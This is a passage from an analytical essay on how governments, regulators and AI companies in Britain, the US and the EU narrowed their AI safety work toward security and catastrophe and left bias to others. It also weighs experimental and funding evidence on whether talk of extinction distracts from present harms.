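The British government was already leaving bias to others when it planned its AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which it focused on misuse and loss of control. The organisers wrote that they didn't mean to play down bias, misinformation or mass automation, but considered these "best addressed by the existing international processes that are underway" and by each country's own policies. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness.

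The AI Safety Institute that the government launched at the summit had a wider remit on paper, with a promise to explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control. In February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

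eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called this a significant departure from the original mandate. Kyle said that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both accounts can be true, since an announcement can promise more than the staff go on to do. But in that case, anyone who read the 2023 announcement and concluded that the institute was handling bias was mistaken even before the new name.

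Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant scheme, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely. This comes close to the neglectedness argument, but Kyle didn't claim that bias had plenty of staff or that an extra person would do more good on security. He justified the new focus by the seriousness of the security risks, and mentioned this other work to show that somebody was still dealing with bias. In a statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle (2025) added that the institute had always had these priorities.

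The grant scheme ended the following month. According to *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a report by Kyle's former department, DSIT, the scheme gave just over £465,000 to four projects. The government had provided £100 million, more than 200 times as much, to start the taskforce that became the institute. This comparison leaves out anything else the department spent on fairness.

The projects found plenty of bias to work on. One team ran a name test on nine language models, using 768 CVs and four ethnic groups. One model favoured Black candidates for a human resources job and Asian candidates for a software engineering job. It also tended to prefer women for the first job and men for the second. A team at King's College London studied a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest, and found that it worked worse for patients with short medical records, including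 younger people and emergency admissions. DSIT published these findings in December 2025, nine months after the funding ended, and named no successor to the scheme.

### Who was left in Britain

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had objected as soon as the government announced the change. He told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan to address these harms if the government's institute didn't.

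Regulators were the obvious candidates for the work. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reported that at least 13 have responsibilities that touch on AI, but none is dedicated to it. Three of them appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. According to the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), the chair asked whether anything fell between their remits. The witness from Ofcom, the communications regulator, said that nothing immediately came to mind, particularly since the other two covered the whole economy.

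One of those two was the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law in Great Britain, so it is the regulator most directly concerned with bias. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the committee that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed for its legal duties. She called this a 35% cut and said the commission had taken on extra work since then, including gender pay gap reporting. The commission has no power to approve or block an AI product before release. Ofcom, by contrast, has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning.

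In Britain, bias falls within the remits of enough institutions to look well covered, but the money and specialists devoted to it suggest otherwise. A new law could help, but a witness told a UK parliamentary committee that ministers had described the scope of their promised AI bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The government had still not introduced the bill by October 2026.

### The American institute

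The United States made a similar change in two steps. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the US AI Safety Institute, had rewritten its agreement with the institute's consortium of outside researchers. The old agreement had encouraged research into models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth. The new one dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and asked researchers to reduce "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre's new instructions were to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

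None of these reasons concerns how many people work on bias, so the American change is not an example of institutions acting on the neglectedness argument. The administration was hostile to the subject of bias as fairness researchers define it, which is the politicisation that Albergotti's sources had feared a year earlier.

In 2024, a safety team in California could have pointed out that a federal institute was encouraging research on discriminatory models and that a federal regulator was supporting Derek Mobley's lawsuit. By the summer of 2025, the institute had dropped the subject, and the regulator was under orders to stop using the legal theory on which the lawsuit mainly rests. The facts behind the argument's last step had changed, even if the team still reasoned the same way.

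### Risks that no company has to track

Companies had already made similar choices in their frontier safety frameworks. With exceptions such as NVIDIA's and Cohere's, these frameworks have no trigger for discrimination, even if a model puts Black users at a disadvantage in housing, employment or the criminal justice system. Silva argues that this affects research too, because the frameworks determine which evaluations people build, and the evaluations influence which studies get funded and published. Whether the companies copied one another or reached the same view separately, a company that leaves bias out has little reason to assume that its rivals cover it.

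A risk can be missing from a framework and still get attention. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, it said it would handle the problem through its usage policies and misuse investigations. Andrew Maynard, who studies risk, accepts in his 2026 paper that this work was real. But OpenAI had published no thresholds for it, made no commitments about how it would respond, and kept no public record of how its approach changed. Maynard calls risks in this position "orphan risks". In the ten-institution example, the rule works only if everyone has an up-to-date count, and outsiders can't count work that a company does at its own discretion and doesn't report.

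Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company chooses to address and the ones regulators choose for it. He found little evidence that manipulation had become more likely in the year before OpenAI took it up again, so he attributes OpenAI's decision to the new laws. If he is right, regulators could also get companies to take up bias.

The EU had an opportunity to do this in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that this made checks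 on such risks voluntary. The final code, published in July 2025, names four risks that the makers of the most advanced models must always assess if they sign:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights, which could include discrimination. But a company can decide that its model poses no such risk.

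One reasonable case for the change doesn't depend on neglectedness. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas a small, old model can discriminate as easily as a new one. The Act also has separate rules for hiring and credit software, but lawmakers postponed them after the drafters wrote the code. Anyone who accepted a weaker code because they expected the rest of the law to cover bias soon will have to wait longer for that coverage.

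### Does talk of catastrophe drain attention from present harms?

Many critics make the related charge that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that are already happening. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If these critics are right, the neglectedness argument is partly self-defeating, because people who promote work on catastrophe would be shrinking the field they count on to deal with bias.

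The best test of the charge is a set of three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people online between February and June 2024, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

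As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. If the headlines distracted people from these harms, the changes should be negative. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

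| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is negative. It narrowly misses being statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and it disappeared in the larger third study. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right. Whichever headlines they had read, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

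But the experiments tested the effect of five headlines within one survey, and years of coverage might have a different effect. People also disagree about how much the result shows. One commentary, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, takes it as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A review of research on how people come to see AI as human, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), reads the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

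The review's reading is better, because someone filling in a survey can rate one risk higher without rating another lower, but an institute that gives a post to biological weapons can't also give it to bias. Public opinion doesn't decide how institutions divide their posts. Kyle wrote that the British institute's new focus matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but participants in these experiments worried more about immediate harms, including bias, than about catastrophe. People may want a security institute to work on security and still want somebody else to work on bias.

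### Evidence on money and attention

In late 2023, a writer on an effective altruist forum who worked in AI governance looked for signs that the surge of concern about extinction that spring had taken money or attention away from AI ethics. The grants suggested that funding had grown instead. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, a rise from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years.

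The writer also compared Google searches, using a model that accounted for growing interest in AI generally. More searches about extinction risk were associated with slightly more searches for "algorithmic bias", though the effect could have been zero, and with fewer searches for copyright. The writer called this weak evidence and acknowledged that foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so a change of mood in the spring might not show in grants by the autumn.

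This is useful evidence against the claim that funding collapsed immediately, but it covers only a few charities over a few months and ends before the changes at the British and American institutes. The writer also argued that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, had included bias. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation shows how quickly evidence that others are covering bias can go out of date, though it doesn't show that the critics were right about distraction, since Trump wasn't acting out of fear of extinction.

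Two forum members also disagreed, without citing figures, about whether attention is a fixed quantity. One compared the charge of distraction to complaining that talk of police incompetence distracts from police corruption, when a scandal about one probably makes editors more interested in the other. The other replied that newspapers assign reporters to particular subjects, so a story about extinction may well replace another story about technology.

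Talk of extinction may also compete less strongly for the public's attention than both sides assume. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it has failed to produce lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, and their advice is meant for other campaigners. If their advice is sound, people who fear catastrophe have a practical reason to keep attention on present harms.

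### A broad or a narrow safety movement

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who reject predictions of extinction from AI, agree with effective altruists about part of the staffing claim. In a 2026 essay for their newsletter, Normal Tech, they argue that society badly underinvests in protection against catastrophes. A 2019 report estimated that adequate preparation for pandemics would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels have made since the 2009 flu pandemic. In cybersecurity, Lloyd's of London won't insure against severe state-backed attacks, and most researchers with the skills to study a collapse of the whole internet don't think the subject is worth their time.

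Institutions can leave a catastrophic risk unaddressed, just as they can bias. For pandemics, Narayanan and Kapoor blame voters for rewarding spending on relief more than on preparation, so the cause isn't necessarily that each institution relies on the others.

Their account supports more work on catastrophic risk but gives less support to a narrow safety team. They think AI amplifies existing weaknesses, and they object to recasting problems such as AI-assisted biological weapons as ones for alignment researchers to solve. On that view, much of the missing work belongs in public health and network security. A safety movement that followed their advice would have to be broad enough to include institutions that don't think of themselves as working on AI.

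Narayanan and Kapoor also think that warnings of extinction distort the news. In the summer of 2026, hacks by large groups of AI agents produced a few headlines. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and got far more coverage. Narayanan and Kapoor give no counts of the coverage, and by their own explanation, the hacks would probably have received little attention anyway, because hacks are always in the news and these did no known harm to ordinary people.

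Their distinction between concern and salience is more useful for assessing the distraction charge. Many people say AI worries them when asked, but in Gallup polls only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and their participants could care a good deal about biased hiring software and still never write to a politician about it. An institution could then drop the subject with few political consequences.
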